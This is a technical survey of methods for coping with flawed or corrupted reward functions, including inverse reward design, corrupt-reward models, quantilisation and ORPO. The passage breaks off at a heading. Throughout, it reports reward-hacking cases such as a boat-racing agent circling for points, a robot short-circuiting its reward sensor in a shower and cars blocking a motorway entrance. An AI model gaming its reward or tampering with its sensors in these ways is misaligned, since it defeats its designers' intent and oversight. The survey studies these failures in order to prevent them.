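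*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring the intended reward from a flawed proxy. In its motivating example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The proxy has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that the designer could have written the same proxy however dangerous lava was, so it treats the value of lava as unknown.

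### From the proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain the path crosses. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the proxy's weights, and φ(v) the average feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment when it optimises weights v. A designer who writes v as the proxy then gets a true reward of w*·φ(v). The model assumes that designers tend to write proxies for which this is high:

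P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*), where Z(w*) = Σ exp(β w*·φ(v)) over all possible proxies v.

The number β measures the designer's reliability. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior probability for each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*).

The posterior over the intended reward depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour give the same posterior, even if their weights are very different.

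Suppose the training environment offers two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Dirt has a known weight of −1. Grass is either −1 or −3, and lava, which is absent from training, is −9, −1 or +7. That makes six possible true rewards, all equally likely at first, and the designer picks a proxy from the same six. The designer chooses −3 for grass and −1 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. With β = 0.5, the robot reasons as follows.

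| True weight of grass | True reward of the dirt route | True reward of the grass route | Chance of a proxy that leads to the dirt route | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −6 | −12 | 95% | 78% |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 27% | 22% |

The robot becomes fairly confident that its designer dislikes grass. It learns nothing about lava, even though the proxy gives lava a specific weight. Each of the three possible weights for lava keeps its probability of one third.

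The example also shows why the formula needs Z. The dirt route is worth −6 under either weight for grass, so the numerator is the same for both. Z takes into account the routes that other proxies would have produced. A designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written a proxy that led to the shorter route.

### Planning with the posterior

Now the robot faces a new map. One route crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt.

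| Route | Lava is −9 | Lava is −1 | Lava is +7 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the lava | −20 | −4 | 12 | −4 | −20 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and maximise the worst case over the sample, which is maximin planning over a randomly drawn reward set. The robot now takes the detour. It would take the detour even if lava were really worth +7, and would then lose 20. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

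The robot can take the worst case over its sampled reward functions once for the whole path or separately at each step. The second option is more cautious because it can combine the worst features of different samples into a reward function that was never sampled. It is also easier to compute, since taking the minimum at each state gives an ordinary reward function. In preliminary tests it was much more robust, probably because the number of samples is finite. Suppose three unfamiliar terrains are each harmful in 10% of posterior draws, independently. Among 50 draws, there is a 98% chance that all three terrains are harmful in at least one draw each, but only a 5% chance that a single draw makes all three harmful.

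Adding a constant to one of the possible rewards can change the maximin choice, so the robot also needs a baseline, a behaviour that counts as zero reward under every set of weights. If the baseline is the lava route, the detour scores 12, −4 or −20 against the lava route's 0, depending on the weights, so the robot chooses the lava route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first sets the initial state to zero, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain. The second uses the average features from training, which encourages the robot to repeat familiar behaviour. The third adjusts for how much reward is available across all paths under each set of weights. The second worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

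### Tests in Lavaland

The original experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. A second version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that treated the proxy as the true reward could head for the lava, whereas one that used inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified.

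A harder version removed the terrain indicators and gave the robot 50 numerical features per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples, and another used the output of a terrain classifier. With the regression proxy, inverse reward design reduced lava entries about as well as in the simple versions. The classifier made the task harder for every method, partly because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

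These experiments show that the posterior and the cautious planner work together as intended. They are weaker evidence that the method is useful, because the measure did not penalise a robot for taking needless detours or failing to reach the target. They also did not test the model of the designer, since no people wrote proxies and the simple versions of the experiments used proxies drawn at random.

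### The cost of comparing every proxy

Z, a sum over possible proxies, is the main computational obstacle. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the agent would behave under that proxy. Six weights with ten possible values each give a million proxies, and with continuous weights the sum becomes an integral.

The training behaviour depends only on the proxy, so the planning doesn't have to be repeated for every candidate true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore store sample paths for each proxy and reuse them. The remaining problem is the number of proxies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations to address it.

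The first sums over a random sample of proxies. They found that adding the candidate true reward to the sample helped. A likely reason is that the sample might otherwise miss the behaviour that suits this candidate best, which would make Z too small and the candidate look too probable.

The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths in the training environment. The robot infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour β times, where β is higher for a more reliable designer.

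### Getting more evidence from the designer

A single proxy may leave a lot of uncertainty about the intended reward, so later methods use more input from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. The method multiplies the likelihoods of all the proxies to compute the posterior, which assumes that the designer's errors are independent. In the grass example, adding a second environment with the same two routes and another proxy that leads to the dirt would raise the probability that grass is −3 from 78% to 93%. That extra confidence would be unjustified if the designer made the same mistake twice.

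Ratner and colleagues tested separate proxies with 30 people designing rewards for a grid world and 60 designing them for a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. On average, people took 51.4% less time when they wrote a separate proxy for each environment than when they wrote one for all the environments, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Separate proxies still led to significantly less regret when the researchers also applied Bayesian inference to the single proxy, so the gain did not come from the inference alone.

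In further grid-world studies, separate proxies worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally. Separate proxies clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. In all these studies, participants saw the desired path and had to reproduce it, which is easier than deciding what the robot should do.

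Mindermann and colleagues address a different gap, which is that a finished proxy shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but not how the designer ranks the alternatives. If a flight-booking program correctly picks a cheap non-stop daytime flight, its designer may never notice that the reward lacks a penalty for overnight flights. The program can discover this omission by asking the designer to compare two reward functions that would each lead to a worse flight, one overnight and one during the day.

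Their algorithm selects the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. The designer either chooses from a short list of reward functions or sets a few weights while the others stay fixed. With a short list, the normalizing constant Z has only one term per option.

The experiments simulated 20 questions in a flight-booking task with 100 flights and in navigation on a 10-by-10 grid, each with 20 features. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret in new environments than the original method. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further. However, the simulated designers followed exactly the model the algorithm assumed, with the same β. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training, such as lava.

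*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) tackles that problem by choosing new training environments. Its algorithm proposes the environment in which the designer's next proxy should be most informative, and the designer then revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by a hand-written measure of difficulty, both with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts. Some of the proposed scenes looked easy but made the car behave badly. Most of the computation goes into planning for every posterior sample in every candidate environment, so 500 samples and 100 candidates would require solving 50,000 planning problems per round.

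*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer, several environments and cautious planning. The designer answers each question separately in every environment of a batch, and the updated posterior carries over to the next batch. In a 12-by-12 grid world with simulated answers, the method identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on how the batches were arranged. Asking about a single environment came close to optimal performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When new features kept appearing in later batches, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

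Liampas compared planning with the worst-case reward at each state to planning with the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance in his tests, but this penalises rewards above the average as much as those below it. Suppose the possible weights for lava were −1, 7 and 15. The lava route would beat the detour in every case, so a worst-case planner would take it. But subtracting the variance of 42.7 from the average of 7 would make each lava cell count as −35.7, so the robot would take the detour. Liampas observed a related problem, known as blindness to success, in which the robot stayed near its starting point instead of seeking the goal.

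A robot may also receive conflicting rewards from two sources. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) adapts inverse reward design to this case. The method simulates behaviour that mixes the two rewards, then infers a posterior over rewards from that behaviour. Following any reward in this posterior yields, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs.

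### If the designer did not get good behaviour in training

There is some evidence that designers adjust their rewards to training behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. This supports the idea that a proxy reflects training behaviour, but a designer who stops at the first satisfactory result has not compared all possible proxies. The designer also judges the behaviour of a particular learning algorithm, which may differ from the optimal behaviour that the inference assumes.

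If the proxy leads to bad behaviour even in training, the method gives the wrong result. Suppose the designer in the grass example had no objection to grass and wrote −3 by mistake. The robot would still assign a 78% probability to grass being worse than dirt, or 98% if it assumed β = 2.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that it is not safe to assume near-optimal training behaviour in their benchmarks. In one benchmark, a proxy for good traffic flow rewards high average speed, and automated cars learn to block a motorway entrance so that no other cars can join. Under inverse reward design, this behaviour would count as evidence that blocking the entrance is good.

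Their alternative keeps the proxy but adds a learned correction to it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice.
3. Update the correction to fit the answers. Where the original proxy ranked two behaviours correctly, prefer to leave their rewards alone. Where it ranked them wrongly, prefer to lower the reward of the worse one.

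They tested this on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world, with simulated preferences. It matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and did so even when the reference policy was random. However, training longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually worsened performance, so the repair did not remove every error an agent could exploit.

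Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free preferences of a particular kind and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens learning updates where a large error seems likely, rather than correcting the proxy.

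### If the designer misunderstands the environment

A designer may also test a proxy only by imagining its results, based on a mistaken understanding of the environment. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of a supervisor who confuses a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward the supervisor considers correct makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single true reward for inverse reward design to find.

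The example depends on the supervisor rewarding the press of a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there. Inverse reward design can account for a known misunderstanding by using the environment the designer had in mind as the training environment. The method goes wrong when the robot doesn't know about the misunderstanding.

Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore infer which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid. Their algorithm uses the proxy and the designer's beliefs, which they assume the robot knows, to list the states that optimal behaviour always visits and those it never visits. It then looks for a policy that visits the first group and avoids the second in the real environment, and asks the designer about any conflicts. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average in five kinds of grid world.

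They report that inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average. But their version did not compute the posterior, and instead gave fixed high and low rewards to the states on the two lists. The result shows the danger of acting on those lists without checking them, but it is not a fair test of the original method.

### If the true reward is not among the candidates

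Cautious planning cannot protect the robot if the true reward is not among the candidates it considers. If the candidate weights for lava were −2, −1 and 0, the worst case for the lava route would be −6, so the robot would choose it over the detour at −8. If the true weight were −9, the lava route's return would be 12 lower than the detour's.

More data may not reveal that the true reward is missing from the candidates. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, while the algorithm's candidate rewards were only weighted sums of features. The algorithm's uncertainty fell, but it still had high regret in new environments. It performed well when the candidates included interactions, even though the queries to the designer still used only weighted sums. The candidates therefore need to include more complex rewards than the proxies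 people can easily write.

Widening the set of candidate rewards also means the designer has to supply more information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how many bits a proxy carries about the true reward. In the lava example, identifying one of six equally likely rewards takes about 2.6 bits, but the designer's choice of proxy supplies only about 0.4 on average, all of them about grass. Bayesian inference can use those bits but cannot supply the rest.

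Marklund and colleagues study agents that optimise a fixed reward for outcomes in complex environments. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information. The argument also applies to planning with the posterior average, because that average is a fixed reward computed from what the designer supplied. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

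## Using observed behaviour when the reward cannot be trusted

When an attacker or designer chooses a reward, the agent can reason back from their purpose, but a faulty sensor or software bug has no purpose to infer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats such faults together with badly written rewards and tampering. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. In another, a real agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high observed reward and losing every race.

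Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function Cₛ for each state s to the usual ingredients:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s).

The true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state. The agent sees its current state and the observed reward there. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the whole process.

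### Why the reward signal is not enough

Suppose the agent knows nothing about the corruption. For every possible true reward function, there is another that replaces each reward r with 1 − r and, with a matching corruption function, produces exactly the same observations. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so its average true rewards in the two cases add to 1. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

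Worst-case regret is often higher than this bound suggests. If the agent can stay in any of n states, the true reward might be 1 in the state it visits least and 0 everywhere else, so its average regret can be as high as 1 − 1/n. An agent that ignores its observations and divides its time equally among the states never has higher regret than that, so learning from the rewards doesn't improve the worst case.

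The agent therefore needs to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Limiting the size of the errors instead would not fit the shower example, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward may be 0.

Even this is not enough for an agent that sees only rewards. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent can stay in any of them. An agent that maximises observed reward stays in the state showing 1. But the true reward there might be 0.1, while the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less than it could at every step, even though only two states are corrupt.

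In the worst case, a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can lose just as much. After exploring, it also settles in some state, and the observed reward there may be corrupt. Averaged over its prior beliefs, though, the Bayesian agent does as well as any agent can.

### Cross-checking the reward

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it cannot use observations from other states to detect a corrupt reading. The remedy is to give the agent data about the rewards of states it is not currently in. In the shower example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is useful.

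Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states, in which case at most q of the observations are wrong and a majority vote gives the right answer.

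Under these conditions, the agent learns the whole reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. The proof relies on a random walk, so its time bound is enormous. With two actions, 100 states and an expected journey of at most 10 steps between any two states, the bound is about 42 trillion steps.

The assumption suits a faulty sensor but not a person who gives the same wrong answer about showers in every room, because the majority vote would confirm the error.

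Everitt and colleagues think two sources of data can realistically meet the conditions. One is stories that convey what people value, since an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe any state. The other is careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe laboratory. The researchers are less confident about demonstrations, because a person's action gives information only about the states it might soon lead to.

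Their example has two states. Whenever the robot lets a person act in state 2, its sensor reports that the person chose the action for staying there, but half the time they end up in state 1. The person may prefer state 2 but have imperfect control, or they may prefer state 1 and have chosen the other action, which works half the time and which the sensor misreported. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the robot can't get evidence in state 1 because the person has no influence there. If the robot assigns a low probability to sensor faults, it stays in state 2 forever, which may be the worst it can do.

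### Choosing at random among good states

An agent without richer data can still avoid relying on a single state with a suspiciously high reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

The guarantee requires good states to be plentiful: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. At most q of the |S| states are corrupt. At least (1 − δ)|S| states then qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about q/((1 − δ)|S|). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to

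1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and 0.36 if 4% are. Randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent seeks out. If the corrupt states were distributed at random, randomising would not help.

Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column shows the average expected from choosing uniformly at random among the qualifying tiles.

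| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Quantilisation clearly beats both forms of Q-learning, including softmax, which also acts randomly but still favours the corrupt tile. With one goal, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so they should perform alike, yet the true reward falls from 0.378 to 0.049 as δ rises. Everitt and colleagues do not explain this drop. The regret bound also does not apply to this grid, because it has too few good tiles.

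In most real tasks, an agent cannot stay in one good state. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that chooses at random among policies that collect their rewards in different states. It must first evaluate every deterministic policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### The rewards that explain an expert

Demonstrations can also replace the reward signal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes an expert and infers which rewards would make the expert's behaviour optimal. These rewards form the feasible set, which is the kind of reward set used in robust planning.

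The set has a linear description. Let ψ be the expert's occupancy measure. A reward function R is feasible if there are state values V such that

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every state and action, and
(1 − γ) Σ σ(s) V(s) − Σ ψ(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ 0.

The first line ensures that the values in V are at least the optimal ones. The second requires the expert's score to match the best possible score. In the two-state example from the start, if the expert stays in A, the conditions reduce to requiring that ten times the reward for staying in A be at least the reward for moving plus nine times the reward for staying in B.

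For an expert who visits every state, there is also a recipe for generating the whole set. Choose any values V and any non-negative penalties for the actions the expert never takes, and set

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) − penalty(s, a).

With the same value in every state and no penalties, the recipe gives a constant reward. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour and gives the agent no basis for choosing a policy. More demonstrations from optimal experts cannot rule it out. The feasible set is also unbounded, because multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another feasible reward.

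This matters only when the agent has to act in a new environment or under new constraints. If the agent faces the same environment as the expert, copying the expert is optimal under every reward in the set.

### Choosing a policy for a new environment

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three approaches. One, used by many existing algorithms, is to pick a single feasible reward and plan with it. This works if the choice is right, but the algorithm could equally pick the constant reward.

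A more cautious agent can look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the feasible set. But if the set is unbounded, every policy may have unlimited regret. Suppose the door from A to B was locked during the demonstrations, so both actions in A left the expert in A. The expert always chose to stay, which shows that staying is worth at least as much as trying the locked door. If the agent now faces the same choice with the door unlocked, the demonstrations give it no information about the value of B.

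- If the agent always stays, the true reward might be k in B and 0 elsewhere. It then loses 0.9k.
- If the agent ever moves, the true reward might be k for staying in A and 0 elsewhere. It then loses an amount proportional to k.

Both rewards are feasible for any positive k, so no policy has a finite maximum regret and the criterion cannot choose between them. (Lazzati and Metelli make the same point with three actions.)

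The usual fix is to consider only rewards between −1 and 1. In the locked-door example, the best policy then has about an 8% chance of moving at each step, and its maximum regret is 0.95. But the limits are arbitrary, and finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, both for this set of rewards and for others.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average regret, which is the same as planning with the average feasible reward, or centroid. The result depends on how the average weights the rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can still favour some policies over others. In one of their examples with four deterministic policies, as γ approaches 1, one policy is optimal for only a sixth of these rewards, whereas an equal split would give it a quarter.

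They therefore put limits on the values V and the penalties in the recipe above, scaled so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards. The average is then easy to find. The values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel out. The penalties average half their maximum for actions the expert avoided and are zero for the expert's own. After rescaling, the centroid is

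- 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited,
- 0 for every other action in those states,
- 1/|A| for every action in states the expert never visited.

If the expert acts randomly but favours better actions, the centroid is instead log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. A related model of random choice divides this probability by that of the expert's most likely action before taking the logarithm.

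| Choice | Guarantee in the new environment | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any feasible reward | None | A linear program, then planning |
| Worst case over bounded rewards | Smallest possible maximum regret over those rewards | Hard in general |
| Centroid | Smallest average regret under the chosen weighting | Counting actions, then planning |

A policy with low average regret can still have high worst-case regret. In the locked-door example, the centroid makes the agent stay in A, where its regret could reach 1.8, almost twice that of the cautious policy.

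The number of demonstrations needed depends strongly on whether the expert is deterministic. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, and each demonstration has at least a 10% chance of visiting any given state. For a deterministic expert, 76 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. For a random expert who takes every action at least 5% of the time, the bound is about 36 million demonstrations to estimate the centroid to within 0.1 with the same confidence.

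Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on ten-by-ten grids. In the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction, and some simulations also made certain cells off limits. The agent mostly repeated the expert's actions wherever the expert had been. A reward for choosing the same actions would be expected to produce this behaviour, but it may not be what the expert wanted. An expert who pressed "right" to reach something on the right would now want to press "left". The simulations compared policies, not scores under a true reward, so they do not show how well the method serves the expert's goals. Lazzati and Metelli also note earlier findings that the log-probability reward can fail in new environments.

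### Experts who make mistakes

A tiny error by the expert can make the feasible set exclude the true reward. In the original two-state example, suppose staying in B is worth 1.12. An expert who stays in A scores 1 instead of the optimal 1.008. An agent that assumes this expert is optimal concludes that staying in B is worth at most 1.111.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how badly a reward fits the expert instead of only accepting or rejecting it. They use the expert's shortfall from the best score under that reward, which is the same suboptimality gap used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. An agent can accept every reward whose shortfall is at most Δ by replacing the 0 in the second condition above with Δ. The constraints remain linear, so maximin planning still takes one linear program if the rewards are also bounded.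 With Δ = 0.01, the limit for staying in B rises to 1.122, high enough to include the true reward.

The threshold is meaningful only if the candidate rewards share a common scale. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who eats a muffin when cake is also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a shortfall of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a shortfall of 1. Dividing the second reward by 100 reduces its shortfall to 0.01 as well, even though the muffin is still worth nothing.

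They also consider an expert whose shortfall is known to lie between L and U. If L is positive, the set of compatible rewards no longer includes the constant reward, because every policy has zero shortfall under it. But the set is then not convex in general, so the linear program no longer works.

Measuring the shortfall also takes far less data than learning the feasible set. Suppose an expert makes a single choice in one of S states. Action 1 has the same unknown reward θ in every state, and action 2 has reward 0. If the expert always takes action 1, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the expert takes action 2 in even one state, θ must be 0. Learning the feasible set therefore requires checking every state, even though the rewards share a simple structure. When all states are equally likely, taking action 2 in one state changes the shortfall by only θ/S, so an agent that tolerates small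 errors does not need to find that state.

The CATY-IRL algorithm tests one candidate reward at a time. It estimates the expert's total reward from demonstrations and the best possible total reward from its own exploration, then takes the difference. In linear Markov decision processes, where a list of features determines the rewards and transitions, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. For ten-step tasks and one reward with values between −1 and 1, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's total reward to within 0.25 with 97.5% confidence.

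If the agent cannot explore, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. Suppose nobody in the data ever tries a certain action, which might lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The expert's shortfall could then be 1 or 0. Lazzati and colleagues propose computing the best and worst values of the shortfall that are consistent with the data.

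If the agent wrongly models how the expert chooses, the resulting errors can be larger than those caused by an occasional mistake by the expert. Suppose an expert takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%. If the agent assumes the expert is optimal, it must conclude the two actions are equally good. If it assumes the expert chooses randomly but favours better actions, it concludes that their values differ by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, times the assumed temperature. The agent cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which assumption is right.

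### When demonstrations protect the agent

How well a demonstration protects an agent from a wrong reward depends on how well the agent knows the expert. Suppose the observed reward for staying in B is 1.2, the other rewards are known to be 1 and 0, and an expert stays in A. If the expert is optimal, the true reward in B is at most 1.111, so the observed reward is wrong and the agent should stay in A. If the expert may fall short of optimal by 0.1, the limit rises to 1.222, and the demonstration no longer contradicts the observed reward.

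An agent faces the same choice in the boat race. The circling strategy earned about 20% more observed reward than winning the race, so a winning human player would fall about a sixth short of the best observed score. The agent can either trust the player and doubt the score, or trust the score and conclude that the player is bad at the game.

Demonstrations help most when the expert knows the true reward independently of the faulty signal and the agent can observe the expert reliably. A player who had learned to race by watching the same score counter might circle the lagoon too. Adding more players trained on that counter would not help, because they would all repeat its error. And if the sensor through which the agent watches the expert is faulty, as in the two-state example where a person's action is misread, the agent learns from corrupt demonstrations instead of a corrupt reward.

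## Planning against every reward correlated with the proxy

An expert's behaviour is evidence about the true reward, while ordinary behaviour, even if mediocre, can help identify the situations in which a proxy is trustworthy. Two recent methods apply this idea with neural networks. Most of the worst-case planners described so far need a list of all the states, which is impossible for tasks like driving in traffic or writing text. A neural-network agent can still plan for the worst case if there is a formula for the worst reward in the set.

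### What makes a proxy reasonable

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds are associated with shorter commutes, so speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow.

To make this precise, they pick a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, and compare the two rewards on the state-action pairs it visits. Let R̃ be the proxy and R the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

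Σ ψ_ref(s, a) R̃(s, a) R(s, a) = r, with r above 0,

where ψ_ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, weighted by time. It places no limit on how much the two rewards differ at pairs the reference policy never visits.

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true score than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The reference policy is the threshold because a designer whose optimised policy does worse would have been better off not optimising.

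Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five simulated environments:

- Traffic: automated cars merge with human drivers. The proxy rewards speed, and the true reward depends on commute time.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy omits their political cost.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The proxy counts the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures health risk.
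- Tomato: a robot waters tomatoes on a grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback): a language model learns from a reward model that predicts people's preferences. A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

In all five cases, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

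### Staying close to the reference policy

Let L(s, a) = ψ(s, a)/ψ_ref(s, a) be the occupancy ratio, which is how many times more of its time a new policy spends on a pair than the reference policy does. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of L − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. Let p be the new policy's score under the rescaled proxy R̃. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the policy's gain in true score over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

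(p − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the numerator. In the proxy's original units, this means maximising the proxy score minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The reference policy has p = 0 and χ² = 0, so its bound is zero and a perfect optimiser would never return a policy with a negative bound, though there may be no policy with a positive one.

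RLHF already uses a similar penalty, the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. ORPO's χ² penalty instead compares where the policies spend their time, because small changes in action can add up. In Glucose, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also grows much faster for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as about 7 in the KL divergence (the logarithm of 1,000) and 999 in χ².

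The table gives median true scores over five training runs. Traffic and Glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
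| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

ORPO beats the reference policy in every environment, although in Pandemic it recovers little of what an agent could achieve with the true reward. These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true score in each environment, so a designer who cannot measure the true score would have to choose the strength some other way.

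### The worst reward in the set

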